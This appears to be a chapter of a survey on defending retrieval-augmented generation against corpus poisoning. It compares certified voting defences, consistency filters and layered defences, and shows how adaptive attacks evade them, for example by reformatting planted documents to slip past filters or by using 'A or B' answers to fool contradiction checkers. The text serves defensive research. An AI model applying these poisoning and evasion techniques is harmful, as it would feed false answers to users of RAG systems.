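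To certify a test question, Xiang and colleagues start with the passages retrieved without an attack and remove the $k'$ lowest-ranked ones. They then work out every answer that $k'$ planted passages could produce. With the keyword method, some keywords always survive and others never do, so the attacker controls only whether those near the threshold survive. They try every combination of these keywords and record the worst answer.

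The published procedure for keywords seems to overlook false keywords that survive when few passages answer the question. With ten passages and the default settings for short answers, a keyword survives if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, not counting abstentions. A false keyword from one planted passage therefore survives if five or fewer passages produce an answer, but not if more do. The procedure considers only keywords from genuine answers, so the certified figures for the keyword method may be too high in these cases. The decoding method does not have this problem.

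### What 38% certified accuracy means

The best-known results are for 100 questions from RealtimeQA, with Mistral 7B, ten passages and one planted passage.

| | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 69% | none |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RobustRAG, decoding | 62% | 37% |
| Plain vote, multiple-choice version | 81% | 71% |

If the certificate is sound, the keyword method answers 38 of the 100 questions correctly whatever single passage an attacker plants. It answers another 33 correctly when there is no attack, but without a guarantee. Many of these answers probably stay correct under most attacks, since accuracy was 72% under each of two known attacks. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between 38% and 72%. An answer counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response also gives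 a false one.

The certificate applies to the questions in the test. With only 100 questions, the certified share for similar questions could plausibly be from 29% to 48%. The designer also can't run the procedure on a live question, because it requires the right answer and an unpoisoned set of passages. The designer can check a plain vote on a live question, because $m$ corrupted passages cannot have changed the winner if the observed margin is more than $2m$.

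Long answers are harder for RobustRAG. On a test of writing short biographies, a language model scored ordinary RAG with Mistral at 78.4 out of 100 and the versions of RobustRAG at 63.4 to 71.2. Their certified scores were 45.6 to 51.2. The 45.6 is an estimate. There were too many possible responses to judge, so Xiang and colleagues took the worst of a random sample of 100, and the true worst case could be lower.

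RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Ten separate answers take less than ten times as long because the model reads only one passage for each. The designer can also group passages and get one answer from each group. Groups of three removed the decoding method's seven-point loss of accuracy on RealtimeQA, but left only four groups to vote, so fewer questions could be certified.

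### Finding the largest group that agrees

RobustRAG loses information because its final answer is built from keywords or from predictions based on single passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose passages, which the model then reads together in full. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked passages.

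If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the system keeps exactly the genuine ones. The genuine passages all agree with each other, and any consistent set containing a planted passage must exclude all of them, so it is smaller.

Shen and colleagues also prove that, even with an imperfect checker, the chance of keeping any planted passage shrinks exponentially as the system retrieves more passages, provided at most a fifth of them are planted. The proof requires the checker to report false contradictions between fewer than $\mu/m$ of genuine pairs, where $m$ is the number of genuine passages and $\mu$ is below one half. That means less than 6.25% for eight genuine passages and less than 1.25% for forty. Retrieving more passages does not make the checker more accurate, so the theorem stops applying as the number grows. The checker in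 the tests was about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% on deliberately difficult examples.

Their simulations are more useful for small numbers of passages. With ten passages, when 5% of genuine pairs were wrongly judged contradictory and 20% or 40% of real contradictions were missed, planted passages rarely got through until there were more than about three.

The theorem and simulations both assume that the checker's errors are independent. But genuine answers often have the same meaning and similar wording, so a planted answer that fools the checker once will probably fool it repeatedly. Shen and colleagues tried an attack of this kind that, like the mild poison in the earlier example, evades the check by weakening the claim. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the planted passage makes the model answer "A or B", which the checker rarely treats as contradicting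 A. When the planted passage ranked first among 50, it reached the final set for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose A when it read the passages together.

A more dangerous passage would support the right answer when read alone and the false one when read with others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but do not test it. RobustRAG with one passage per group is immune to this attack, because the model never reads a planted passage next to a genuine one.

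In exchange for that weakness, ReliabilityRAG gives much better long answers. The next table shows results with GPT-4o-mini when an attacker has planted one of the ten passages, with an instruction to give a particular answer.

| | Natural Questions: no attack | Poison ranked first | Poison ranked last | Biographies: no attack | Poison ranked first | Poison ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
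| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

With Mistral, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. Most of the added time was spent producing the separate answers, and checking for contradictions took only 0.03 seconds.

### Trusting the top-ranked passages

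Searching for the largest consistent set becomes slow with many passages. For 50 passages, Shen and colleagues therefore draw 20 random samples of two passages each, favouring higher-ranked passages, and apply the same method to the 20 resulting answers. If planted passages have 10% of the total weight in the draw, a sample is clean, meaning it contains no planted passage, with probability $0.9^2=0.81$. Shen and colleagues prove that at least half of the samples are then clean with probability at least 97.86%. The exact probability is about 99.96%.

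In the tests, the top-ranked passage had about 10% of the weight, yet a planted passage in that position reached the final set for 61.4% of questions. A clean sample is useful only if it contains the answer, and on average 19% to 31% of the retrieved passages contained it, depending on the dataset. Many clean samples would therefore have led the model to abstain, leaving the poisoned samples with a larger share of the votes.

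Giving more weight to high-ranked passages helps if the attacker can plant passages only at low ranks. On RealtimeQA, the attack produced its intended answer about 22% of the time when the planted passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG did better when the planted passage ranked first. Shen and colleagues argue that the top rank is hard to reach in web search, because search engine developers have spent decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues do not use rank as evidence, because attackers can influence it.

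Xiang and colleagues have the stronger case for most RAG systems. A retriever that ranks by similarity doesn't account for a source's reputation, and attackers write planted documents to match the question closely. Even Shen and colleagues used a reranker that set the final order by relevance, and they placed the poisoned documents at chosen ranks without testing which ranks an attacker could reach.

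### Votes over subsets

A passage read alone may lack context, so a designer might prefer to have the model answer from small subsets. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, retrieve eight passages and consider all 56 subsets of three. When $e$ of $K$ passages are planted, the share of subsets of size $n$ that contain no poison is

$$\binom{K-e}{n}\Big/\binom{K}{n}.$$

Suppose every clean subset leads to the right answer and every subset with a poisoned passage leads to the attacker's answer. The table compares a vote over all 56 subsets with an answer from one subset drawn in secret.

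| Planted passages among eight | Clean subsets of three | Clean share | Attack success against a vote | Attack success against one random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 of 56 | 0.625 | 0% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 20 of 56 | 0.357 | 100% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 10 of 56 | 0.179 | 100% | 82.1% |

A vote is better than the random draw only while most subsets are clean. A designer who is sure that at most one passage is planted should therefore use the vote. One who expects two or more could limit the damage by drawing at random, though the attacker would still usually succeed.

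Each extra passage that the model reads together lowers the number of planted passages that the vote can withstand. When the model reads one passage at a time, the vote withstands three planted passages. When it reads subsets of two, the vote withstands two, because 54% of the subsets still contain no planted passage.

PRA-RAG compares subsets of passages by their embeddings instead of voting on answers. It looks for the smallest ball, centred on one subset, that contains more than half of all the subsets, then gives the language model a weighted average of the central subset's embeddings. This is meant to select a subset typical of the majority, so the certificate requires clean subsets to outnumber the rest. With the default settings, the certificate covers one planted passage.

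The certificate limits the angle by which the attack can shift the chosen subset's embedding, but it does not guarantee the answer. Against the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) with Mistral and 1.74 radians (about 100 degrees) with Vicuna, another small open model. At 90 degrees the cosine similarity is zero, so the Vicuna limit permits a shift to an unrelated meaning. To ensure that the chosen subset is clean, Tan and colleagues also assume that poisoned subsets lie clearly apart from most clean ones, though elsewhere in the paper they say they do not need this assumption. An attacker who imitates genuine passages would try to violate it.

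PRA-RAG performed better in tests than its certificate guarantees. With Vicuna on MS-MARCO questions, it was 68% accurate under attack and the attacker succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 40% and 7% for RobustRAG. Tan and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 20%, but they round down the number of planted passages, so only one of the eight was planted. In another test they planted four passages among twenty. Only 49% of three-passage subsets and 28% of five-passage subsets were then clean, but the attack still succeeded at most 3% of the time. The existing attack evidently did not exploit the lack of a clean majority, though one designed for PRA-RAG might.

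PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. Much of the gap may come from implementation, since Xiang and colleagues measured less than 2 seconds for RobustRAG on short answers. PRA-RAG's time rose to 68 seconds when it considered all 560 subsets of three from 16 passages, and sampling 200 of those subsets reduced it to 11 seconds.

### Splitting documents before retrieval

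*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) applies voting earlier, when the system chooses which documents to retrieve. RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings of every combination of a given size. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten averaged embeddings per document. The system runs a separate search for each combination and keeps the documents that appear in the most results.

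Suppose an attacker inserts text into two of a document's five fragments to make it rank higher. Of the ten possible combinations of three fragments, nine contain at least one altered fragment, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues reason that averaging dilutes a single altered fragment, so the attack influences only those three searches and loses the vote. They assume this dilution but do not prove it. They also acknowledge that the usual guarantee for such votes no longer holds when each search returns several documents, because a planted document can appear in many lists without ranking first in any.

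RAGPart limits how much of a document the attacker can alter, whereas RobustRAG limits how many passages the attacker can plant. RAGPart is therefore best suited to attacks that add text to an otherwise irrelevant document. An attacker who writes the whole document can make every fragment relevant to the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that their defences cannot stop a document that plainly states "The capital of France is Berlin". Their success rates also measure retrieval rather than final answers.

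RAGPart has the advantage of needing no extra calls to the language model. In the paper's example with a million documents, embedding each fragment once takes about a sixth of the computation needed to embed every combination.

### Planting one passage too many

A RobustRAG certificate assumes a limit on how many of the retrieved passages are planted, not on how many the attacker plants in total. The designer may have little control over how many planted passages the system retrieves. An attacker who knows that a certificate covers two passages will plant at least three.

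Suppose each planted document has an independent 90% chance of entering the top ten, and the vote tolerates up to two planted documents there. With two planted documents, the guarantee always holds. With three, it holds only when the retriever misses at least one, which happens 27% of the time. With five, it holds less than 1% of the time. When more than two reach the top ten, the attack may still fail, but the certificate cannot be used to tell how often.

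Six correct votes, as in the example, is also more than usual. On RealtimeQA, about a quarter of the retrieved passages contain the answer, so a more typical vote has three passages for the right answer and seven abstentions. An attacker who replaces two of those three with planted passages wins the vote two to one. Before testing larger attacks, Shen and colleagues replaced passages that lacked the answer with rephrased copies of ones that had it. With four of the ten passages poisoned, ReliabilityRAG was about 52% accurate on RealtimeQA and RobustRAG about 26%. Both would probably do worse with the original passages.

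A vote also cannot distinguish honest agreement from planted agreement. TRACE had the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found that in about 40% of TRACE's false alarms on clean retrievals, the recurring word was part of the correct answer.

A certificate covering two passages, like a random draw from the top 50, gives much more protection if the attacker needs a separate trusted account for each document. A designer could strengthen this effect by giving each source only one vote, however many documents it submits.

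### Questions that need several passages

Reading passages separately works only if individual passages contain the whole answer. To say which of two films came out first, for example, a model may need one passage about each film. If it reads either passage alone, it should abstain, which leaves no answers to vote on. The form of ReliabilityRAG that Shen and colleagues tested can make this worse, because it discards passages that lead the model to abstain.

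Larger groups help only a little. If two needed passages fall at random among ten and the system reads them in five pairs, the chance that they share a pair is one in nine. Even then, only that pair supports the right answer, and a single planted passage in another pair can tie the vote. If the system instead reads every subset of three from eight passages, only six of the 56 subsets contain both needed passages, so 11% support the right answer before any attack.

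Measurements of the loss vary. On HotpotQA without an attack, Tan and colleagues found that RobustRAG reduced Vicuna's accuracy from 55% to 44%, but Mistral's accuracy was 55% without it and 57% with it. Perhaps Mistral could answer many of these questions from one passage or from its training. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer.

The RobustRAG paper suggests splitting a complex question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. The attacker would then need to corrupt only one intermediate answer. If 38% of simple questions have a certificate, and a complex question depends on two independent simple ones, only about 14% of complex questions would have one. A designer could answer from each passage separately only when a single passage is enough to answer the question, but an attacker could then target the questions that need several passages.

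## A three-layer defence tested against an attacker who knows it

A designer who doubts that any single filter, ranking rule or vote is enough can use several in a row, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a defence with three such layers and then attacked it themselves. The defence almost eliminated the attack they had designed it for, but it lost most of its effect when they changed the attack slightly.

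### An ingestion filter, a trust score and a panel of models

TriShieldRAG's ingestion filter gives each incoming document a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on signs such as repetitive wording and telltale formatting. It keeps documents that score 0.5 or higher out of the corpus. The design also includes a check for documents far from the corpus's average meaning, but the software never calculated that average, so the check had no effect in the tests.

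After retrieval, the system gives each passage $d$ a trust score:

$$\text{trust}(d)=0.45\,p(d)+0.35\,c(d)+0.20\,r(d).$$

Here $p(d)$ is a rating of the passage's source, and $r(d)$ is the passage's similarity to the question. The consistency score $c(d)$ is the share of the passage's words that also appear in the other retrieved passages. The system drops passages with a trust score below 0.35. Similarity has the smallest weight because attackers control it most directly.

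Three language models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and a small version of Llama 3.2) then answer from the remaining passages. If at least two agree, the system gives their answer. If not, it drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and accepts the result of a second vote. A question can therefore take six model calls instead of one.

### From 1% to 62%

Mohanty and colleagues first planted texts that Zou and colleagues had published with PoisonedRAG, using five for each of 100 questions. The system retrieved five passages per question. On Natural Questions, the ingestion filter stopped the planted texts for 99 of the 100 questions.

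They then acted as an attacker who has read the filter's specification but has no access to the retriever. This attacker changed the documents' presentation but not their false claims, and the filter caught none of the 500 adapted documents. A superficial change was enough, as it was with the synonyms that got entries past MEMSAD. A single formatting check had given every original document a score of exactly 0.5, the minimum for rejection. The adapted documents scored between 0.10 and 0.31.

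The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer. The last column assumes that the attacker picks whichever version works better.

| | Original attack | Adapted attack | Attacker's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defence | 79% | 56% | 79% |
| Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, no defence | 89% | 86% | 89% |
| HotpotQA, TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% | 85% |

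Mohanty and colleagues conclude from the two results for the adapted attack that the defence was useless on HotpotQA and harmful on Natural Questions. This is slightly too harsh, because an attacker facing an undefended system has no reason to adapt. If the attacker uses the more successful version of the attack against each system, the defence lowers the success rate by 17 percentage points on Natural Questions and 4 on HotpotQA. Mohanty and colleagues also write that the attacker loses nothing by adapting, but on Natural Questions adapting lowered the success rate against the undefended system by 23 points. The ingestion filter pushes the attacker towards a weaker document, as the strict setting did in the earlier example with two poisons.

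The ingestion filter alone might have worked better than all three layers together. It stops nearly all the original documents but none of the adapted ones, so the attacker's better option on Natural Questions would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 62% against all three layers. This difference may not hold elsewhere. Repeated runs gave similar results, but they used the same 100 questions, and the difference disappeared on HotpotQA.

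### Why the layers failed together

Suppose each of three layers lets through 20% of planted documents. If their mistakes are independent, $0.2^3=0.8\%$ of the documents get past all three, but if the layers all miss the same documents, 20% do.

Partial overlap between the layers' mistakes is also a serious problem. Suppose 10% of planted documents get past every layer, and the layers' other mistakes are independent. Each layer still misses 20% in total, but about 10.1% of planted documents now get past all three, roughly 13 times as many as with full independence. An attacker who learns what the 10% have in common can make every planted document that way, and nearly all of them will get through.

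In TriShieldRAG, the trust score and the panel of models share a weakness because both evaluate the retrieved passages as a group. Several texts that support the same false claim use many of the same words, which raises one another's consistency scores. The models then receive what looks like agreement among several sources.

Mohanty and colleagues had expected genuine passages to score higher for consistency as long as fewer than half of the retrieved passages were planted. When they tested this on three datasets, planted passages began to score higher at a share of 0.214 on Natural Questions, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. If five passages are retrieved, the consistency score therefore favours the genuine ones only when at most one passage is planted for the first two datasets, or at most two for MS MARCO.

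Their prediction of one half came from counting documents, but the consistency score counts shared words. They then tried a formula based on how much the planted and genuine passages resemble each other. They used it to predict a crossover below 0.214 for MS MARCO, but abandoned it when the measured value was more than twice as high. MS MARCO's genuine passages resemble one another more than expected because they are short web snippets full of stock phrases. A designer would have to measure the crossover for each corpus.

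The tests also favoured the defence because the system labelled the planted documents as coming from an untrusted source, which lowered their trust scores by 0.18 compared with documents from an unknown one. To outrank a genuine passage with the same similarity to the question, a planted passage needed a consistency score more than 0.51 higher. With an ordinary source label, any advantage in consistency would have been enough. Even so, when four of the five passages were planted, a planted passage was the most trusted for 32% of Natural Questions and 63% of HotpotQA questions.

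### Agreement among models that read the same passages

To test the panel, Mohanty and colleagues varied the number of planted passages among the five retrieved for each of the 100 Natural Questions. They used the adapted documents, so the ingestion filter had no effect.

| Planted passages | Attack success | Average agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
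| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all five passages were planted, and their answers were then almost always wrong. In the table, agreement falls as planted and genuine passages compete, then rises again when no genuine passages are left. This differs from Mohanty and colleagues' description of agreement as "anti-correlated with correctness". Low agreement can therefore be a useful warning that a set is partly poisoned, but high agreement cannot distinguish a clean set from a completely poisoned one.

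Using models from three companies does not solve this problem, because they all read the same evidence, unlike the separate votes behind RobustRAG's certificate.

Mohanty and colleagues attribute the extra six points of attack success on Natural Questions to the second vote. They argue that when the models disagree, the system discards its least trusted passages, which by then are the genuine ones. In the experiment above, the second vote never led to a discard when three or four passages were planted. It did so most often when none were planted, on 11 of the 100 questions, because the models had worded the same fact differently. The first vote may be a better explanation. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the passages conflicted, and the two smaller models outvoted it.

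### Limits from both sides

Let $V(x)$ be the success rate of the attacker's best response to defence $x$. A test with a fixed attack gives only a lower limit on $V(x)$, while a certificate gives an upper limit $C(x)$:

$$L(x,P_{\text{found}})\;\le\;V(x)\;\le\;C(x).$$

For TriShieldRAG on Natural Questions, the original attack showed only that $V(x)$ was at least 1%. The adapted attack raised this lower limit to 62%. The upper limit is still 100% because there is no certificate. A longer search for attacks could raise the lower limit, but failing to find a stronger attack would not reduce the upper limit.

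To establish that defence A has a better worst case than defence B, a designer needs an upper limit on the attack success rate against A that is below a lower limit for B. If a certificate limits attacks on A to a 40% success rate and a known attack on B succeeds 55% of the time, A has the better worst case. If the only result for A is that an old attack succeeded 1% of the time, either defence could have the better worst case.

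Both limits are also subject to sampling error. With 100 questions, a measured rate of 62% is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 71%.

### How much an adaptive test finds

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs documents against it, so an adaptive test should give a lower limit closer to the true worst case. Across security research, many defences that stopped existing attacks have failed against attacks designed for them. But a test can be called adaptive and still reveal few weaknesses.

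*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, which shares its name with a 2026 defence. RAGuard retrieves three times as many passages as the model needs, then removes any passage if the wording of either half is unusually unpredictable, if the two halves differ greatly in predictability, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question.

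RAGuard was tested against two attacks intended to evade its filters. In one, GPT-4 wrote new planted texts, though its instructions did not mention the filters. In the other, people rewrote the planted texts to resemble genuine ones. RAGuard's answers were still 97.0% to 99.9% accurate across five datasets. The human rewriting made the texts easier to catch. The filters missed 0.8% to 2.3% of the rewritten texts, compared with 3.2% to 7.7% of the originals. An attacker who knew the defence could have submitted the originals instead, so the rewritten texts were not a best response.

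*Divide and Doubt* later showed that those tests had missed a much stronger attack. Chen and colleagues varied the planted texts and included one that cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer. Their attack used no access to the retriever's parameters and no feedback from the defence. It succeeded against RAGuard on 64%, 70% and 57% of HotpotQA questions with three models, compared with 5%, 8% and 4% for the original PoisonedRAG attack. They had designed it mainly for defences that look for similar or conflicting passages, yet it was a much better response to RAGuard than either of the attacks designed specifically for RAGuard.

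No single attack was best in every case. On Natural Questions, the new attack did worse than PoisonedRAG in 9 of 27 combinations of model and system when neither attack had access to the retriever's parameters. A designer should therefore look for the most successful attack on each defence separately.

A defence can also be weak when a new attack succeeds only about as often as an old one. Against RobustRAG on HotpotQA, the new attack succeeded on 61%, 76% and 72% of questions, and PoisonedRAG on 59%, 74% and 72%. Both attacks planted five documents per question, and the system retrieved only five passages. RobustRAG cannot withstand that many planted passages, however the attacker words them.

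In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) gave the attacker more knowledge but only one planted document per question. The attacker had the retriever's parameters and knew which type of reranker the system used. Without a defence, the attack changed 57.5% of answers. A small reranker reduced this to 46.8%, and an attack designed for that reranker raised it to 51.2%. The adaptive attack thus reversed about two fifths of the reduction, but took 42 minutes per document instead of 15.

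| Defence and source of the test | What the attacker knew | Existing attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriShieldRAG, Mohanty and colleagues | The ingestion filter's rules | 1% success | 62% success |
| RAGuard, Cheng and colleagues | How the filters work | 98.8% accuracy | 97.8% and 99.0% accuracy |
| RAGuard, Chen and colleagues | Neither the retriever's parameters nor the defence's decisions | 4–8% success | 57–70% success |
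| Small reranker, Qian | The retriever's parameters and the type of reranker | 46.8% success | 51.2% success |

The TriShieldRAG and Qian figures are for Natural Questions, and the RAGuard figures are for HotpotQA. The rows cannot be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different poison budgets and different knowledge.

Qian also tested several defences that no adaptive attacker has yet tried to break. Larger rerankers kept the planted document out of the top ten more often than the small one did. Combining keyword search, a reranker and separate answers from ten passages reduced attack success to 21.3% but made the system eleven times slower. That 21.3% is not comparable with the 51.2% for the small reranker, because only the second figure comes from an adaptive attack.

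### Layers that are independent against one attack

Cheng and colleagues' theorem about RAGuard's accuracy multiplies the miss rates of its three filters, which assumes that their mistakes are independent. Their tests seem to support this. On Natural Questions, the two predictability checks together missed 11% of PoisonedRAG texts, and the similarity check alone missed 31%. If the mistakes were independent, the combined miss rate would be 3.3%, and the measured rate was 3.8%. On MS MARCO, the filters together missed only 7.6% of the texts, compared with the 28% expected if their mistakes were independent.

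Qian's results show a similar pattern. Keyword search and a reranker together lowered attack success from 57.5% to 41.5%, and generating separate answers from five passages alone lowered it to 38.2%. If the two reductions were independent, using all of these defences would lower it to about 28%, and the measured rate was 25.6%.

All these figures come from attacks not designed against the combined layers. Whether two filters make independent mistakes depends partly on the documents, which the attacker chooses. A designer who multiplies miss rates from a fixed attack therefore assumes that the attacker will not look for documents that several layers miss.

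RAGuard's theorem also assumes that planted texts are as rare among the retrieved passages as in the whole corpus, although attackers write them to be retrieved for particular questions. The printed formula is too weak to be a useful certificate because, with five passages, it never guarantees an accuracy above about 3%, whatever the filters' miss rates. The proof appears to multiply by a term where it should divide.

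### What the attack success rate can hide

Even a perfect search for attacks leaves the question of what counts as a success. Dahal and Xiong collected four answers to each question, covering every combination of clean or poisoned documents with and without a defence. This shows which attacks a defence prevents and which it introduces, by giving the attacker's answer where the undefended system did not:

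$$\text{successes after}=\text{successes before}-\text{prevented}+\text{introduced}.$$

An adapted version of the TrustRAG filter, tested on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, prevented 20 successful attacks but introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. An adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method prevented 15 and introduced 15. A designer could accurately report that TrustRAG blocked a third of the successful attacks, even though the system gave the attacker's answer as often as before. Reporting the attack success rate over all questions, which was 60% with and without the filter, would make this clear but would leave out the 40 answers that the filter changed.

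Those counts treat any answer that mentions the attacker's claim as a successful attack. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended system mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. A careful defence can therefore look worse because it tells the user what is wrong with a planted passage.

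The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two defences. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, 42 answers from the keyword method and 46 from TrustRAG mentioned the attacker's claim. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the counts were 20 and 7.

The judge is not fully reliable either. In a sample of 95 answers, it gave the same verdict as a human reader on 64 and marked most of the rest as uncertain. TrustRAG's lower count may also partly reflect vague answers. Without an attack, the judge could not tell whether TrustRAG's answer was correct on 147 of 200 HotpotQA questions, compared with 80 for the undefended system.

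Some studies measure only how much poisoning increases the error rate, which can also make a defence look better than it is. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG raised the number of answers mentioning the attacker's claim by 12 per 100 on clean documents. That change alone made the increase caused by poisoning 12 percentage points smaller, so the defence would seem to have helped.

Dahal and Xiong also tried instructing the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With that instruction, the share of answers endorsing the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Their main tests used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and a stronger model might follow the instruction better.

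### What a robustness claim should state

A low success rate can also reflect a fragile attack. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often test attacks on very short documents and with the exact questions the attacker expected. Practical systems split long documents into pieces, which can cut a planted text in two, and users word their questions in many ways. In the paper's tests, older attacks became 40–50% less successful when users reworded the questions.

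Hu and colleagues then trained a model to write planted texts that would survive both problems. The attack's success rate fell by only 7% when questions were reworded. The attacker had no access to the target system, yet on a set of questions about Harry Potter the attack succeeded 88% of the time with Llama 3 8B, compared with 54% for the best older attack. A designer who tested a defence only against the older attacks could credit it for failures caused by the attacks' own fragility. Running each attack on the same system with the defence switched off would help to distinguish those failures from the ones the defence caused.

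Anyone who calls a defence robust should say what the attacker knew about each layer, what access the attacker had to the retriever, and whether the attacker could revise documents after seeing the defence's decisions. They should also give the poison budget, the number of passages retrieved, and some measure of how hard the attacker searched. The main result should be the best attack found against the complete defence, alongside the best attack found against the same system without it. The report should define success, distinguish retrieval from final answers, and give the accuracy and false positive rate when there is no attack. Any certified figure should appear next to its assumptions.

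TriShieldRAG was tested on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with five planted documents per question and five passages retrieved. An attacker who knew the ingestion filter's rules obtained the intended answer 62% of the time, compared with 79% for the better of the two attacks without the defence. The attacker had no access to the retriever and changed only the presentation of existing texts, and the system had already labelled the planted documents as untrusted. A stronger attacker might do better, and there is no certified limit on how much better.

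## When the attacker is not the one the model assumes

The tests of TriShieldRAG and RAGuard varied what the attacker knew about the defence, which is only one of the assumptions in the worked examples. Those examples assume that the designer knows the attacker's payoffs, and that a single attacker sees the policy and finds the exact best response to it. Real attackers will often differ from these assumptions. In some games the difference barely lowers the designer's payoff, and in others it makes a policy that looked optimal perform very badly.

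### A small error in the attacker's payoffs

In Conitzer and Sandholm's small game, the leader wants the follower to play Right, and the follower does so only if the leader plays Up at most half the time. If the leader plays Up 49% of the time, the leader's expected payoff is 3.49. At 51%, the follower switches to Left and the leader's expected payoff falls to 1.51.

A wrong estimate of the follower's payoffs does the same damage. Suppose the leader thinks the follower gets 1 when the leader plays Up and the follower plays Left, but the true payoff is 1.1. If the leader plays Up 49% of the time, the follower gets 0.54 from Left and 0.51 from Right, so it chooses Left and the leader gets 1.49. If the leader had known the true payoff, it could have played Up 47% of the time and received 3.47.

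The filter that chooses randomly between a strict and a lenient setting is much less sensitive to a wrong assumption about the attacker. It is strict 60% of the time, so if the strong poison is worth 1.1 instead of 1, the attacker gains 0.44 on average by using it, and the designer's loss rises from 0.58 to 0.62. A designer who knew the true value could only have reduced the loss to 0.59.

Both policies leave the follower nearly indifferent between two replies. In the filter game, the strong and the mild poison do the designer equal harm at the point of indifference. In the other game, the leader gets 2 less from Left than from Right, even though the two are equally good for the follower.

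More generally, suppose the attacker's payoff from documents $P$ is $L(x,P)+e(P)$, where $L$ is the harm to the designer and $e(P)$ is never larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. If the attacker is indifferent between $P_1$ and $P_2$, then

$$|L(x,P_1)-L(x,P_2)|=|e(P_2)-e(P_1)|\le 2\varepsilon.$$

In a game close to zero-sum, $\varepsilon$ is small, so an attacker who switches between equally attractive replies cannot change the designer's loss by much. When $\varepsilon$ is large, the same switch can increase that loss sharply.

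An anonymous attacker who wants a false answer and risks only a throwaway account is close to the zero-sum case. Policies that rely on deterrence fall outside that case, and they can fail if the designer slightly underestimates the attacker's gain. In the earlier inspection example, the attacker gains 1 from undetected poison and loses 1 when caught, so inspecting 51% of the time keeps the attacker away and the designer loses only 0.10. If the attacker instead gains 1.1, planting poison becomes worthwhile and the designer loses 0.59. Ranking rules that reward authors for useful pages can fail in the same way, because an author who is nearly indifferent between a useful page and a useless one may choose the useless one.

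The designer may also misjudge what the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues consider attackers who want a particular wrong answer, a biased answer, or invented content. An attacker who only wants to slant an answer might find a mild poison nearly as useful as a strong one. If the mild poison in the filter example is worth 0.6 instead of 0.4, the designer's loss rises to 0.78. Most of the increase is unavoidable, since the designer would still lose 0.72 with the best policy against this attacker.

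### Optimal mixing is usually unstable

The jump in Conitzer and Sandholm's game is typical of games whose best commitment is a mixed strategy. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that gives the leader less. Their main theorem applies to games in which each player has finitely many options and an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. If the follower's payoffs are fixed in any way and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal commitment is unique and is either a single fixed action or an unstable mixed strategy.

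If the follower's payoffs are also random, an optimal fixed action is stable, again with probability one. The leader's optimal strategy is then either a stable fixed action or an unstable mixture.

If the follower had only one best response to a mixed commitment, the leader could shift the probabilities slightly in either direction without changing that response. The leader's payoff is linear in the probabilities, so a shift in one direction would be at least as good, and the mixture could not be the unique optimum. A uniquely optimal mixture must therefore leave the follower indifferent between at least two best responses. When the payoffs are random, the probability that those responses give the leader exactly the same payoff is zero.

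The paper's two-by-two example gives the follower the same payoffs as in Conitzer and Sandholm's game. If the leader's payoffs are $a$ and $b$ in the first row and $c$ and $d$ in the second, an optimum at one half is stable only if $a-b+c-d=0$. In their game this sum is $2-4+1-3=-4$, and half its absolute value is 2, which equals the drop in the leader's payoff from 3.5 to 1.5.

Bulinski and colleagues also show that the drop is rarely tiny. If the leader's payoffs are uniformly distributed between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the optimum is mixed and the drop is at most $\Delta$ is no more than $\Delta/W$ times a constant that depends on how many options the players have. A large drop is not necessarily likely, because the optimum may be a fixed action.

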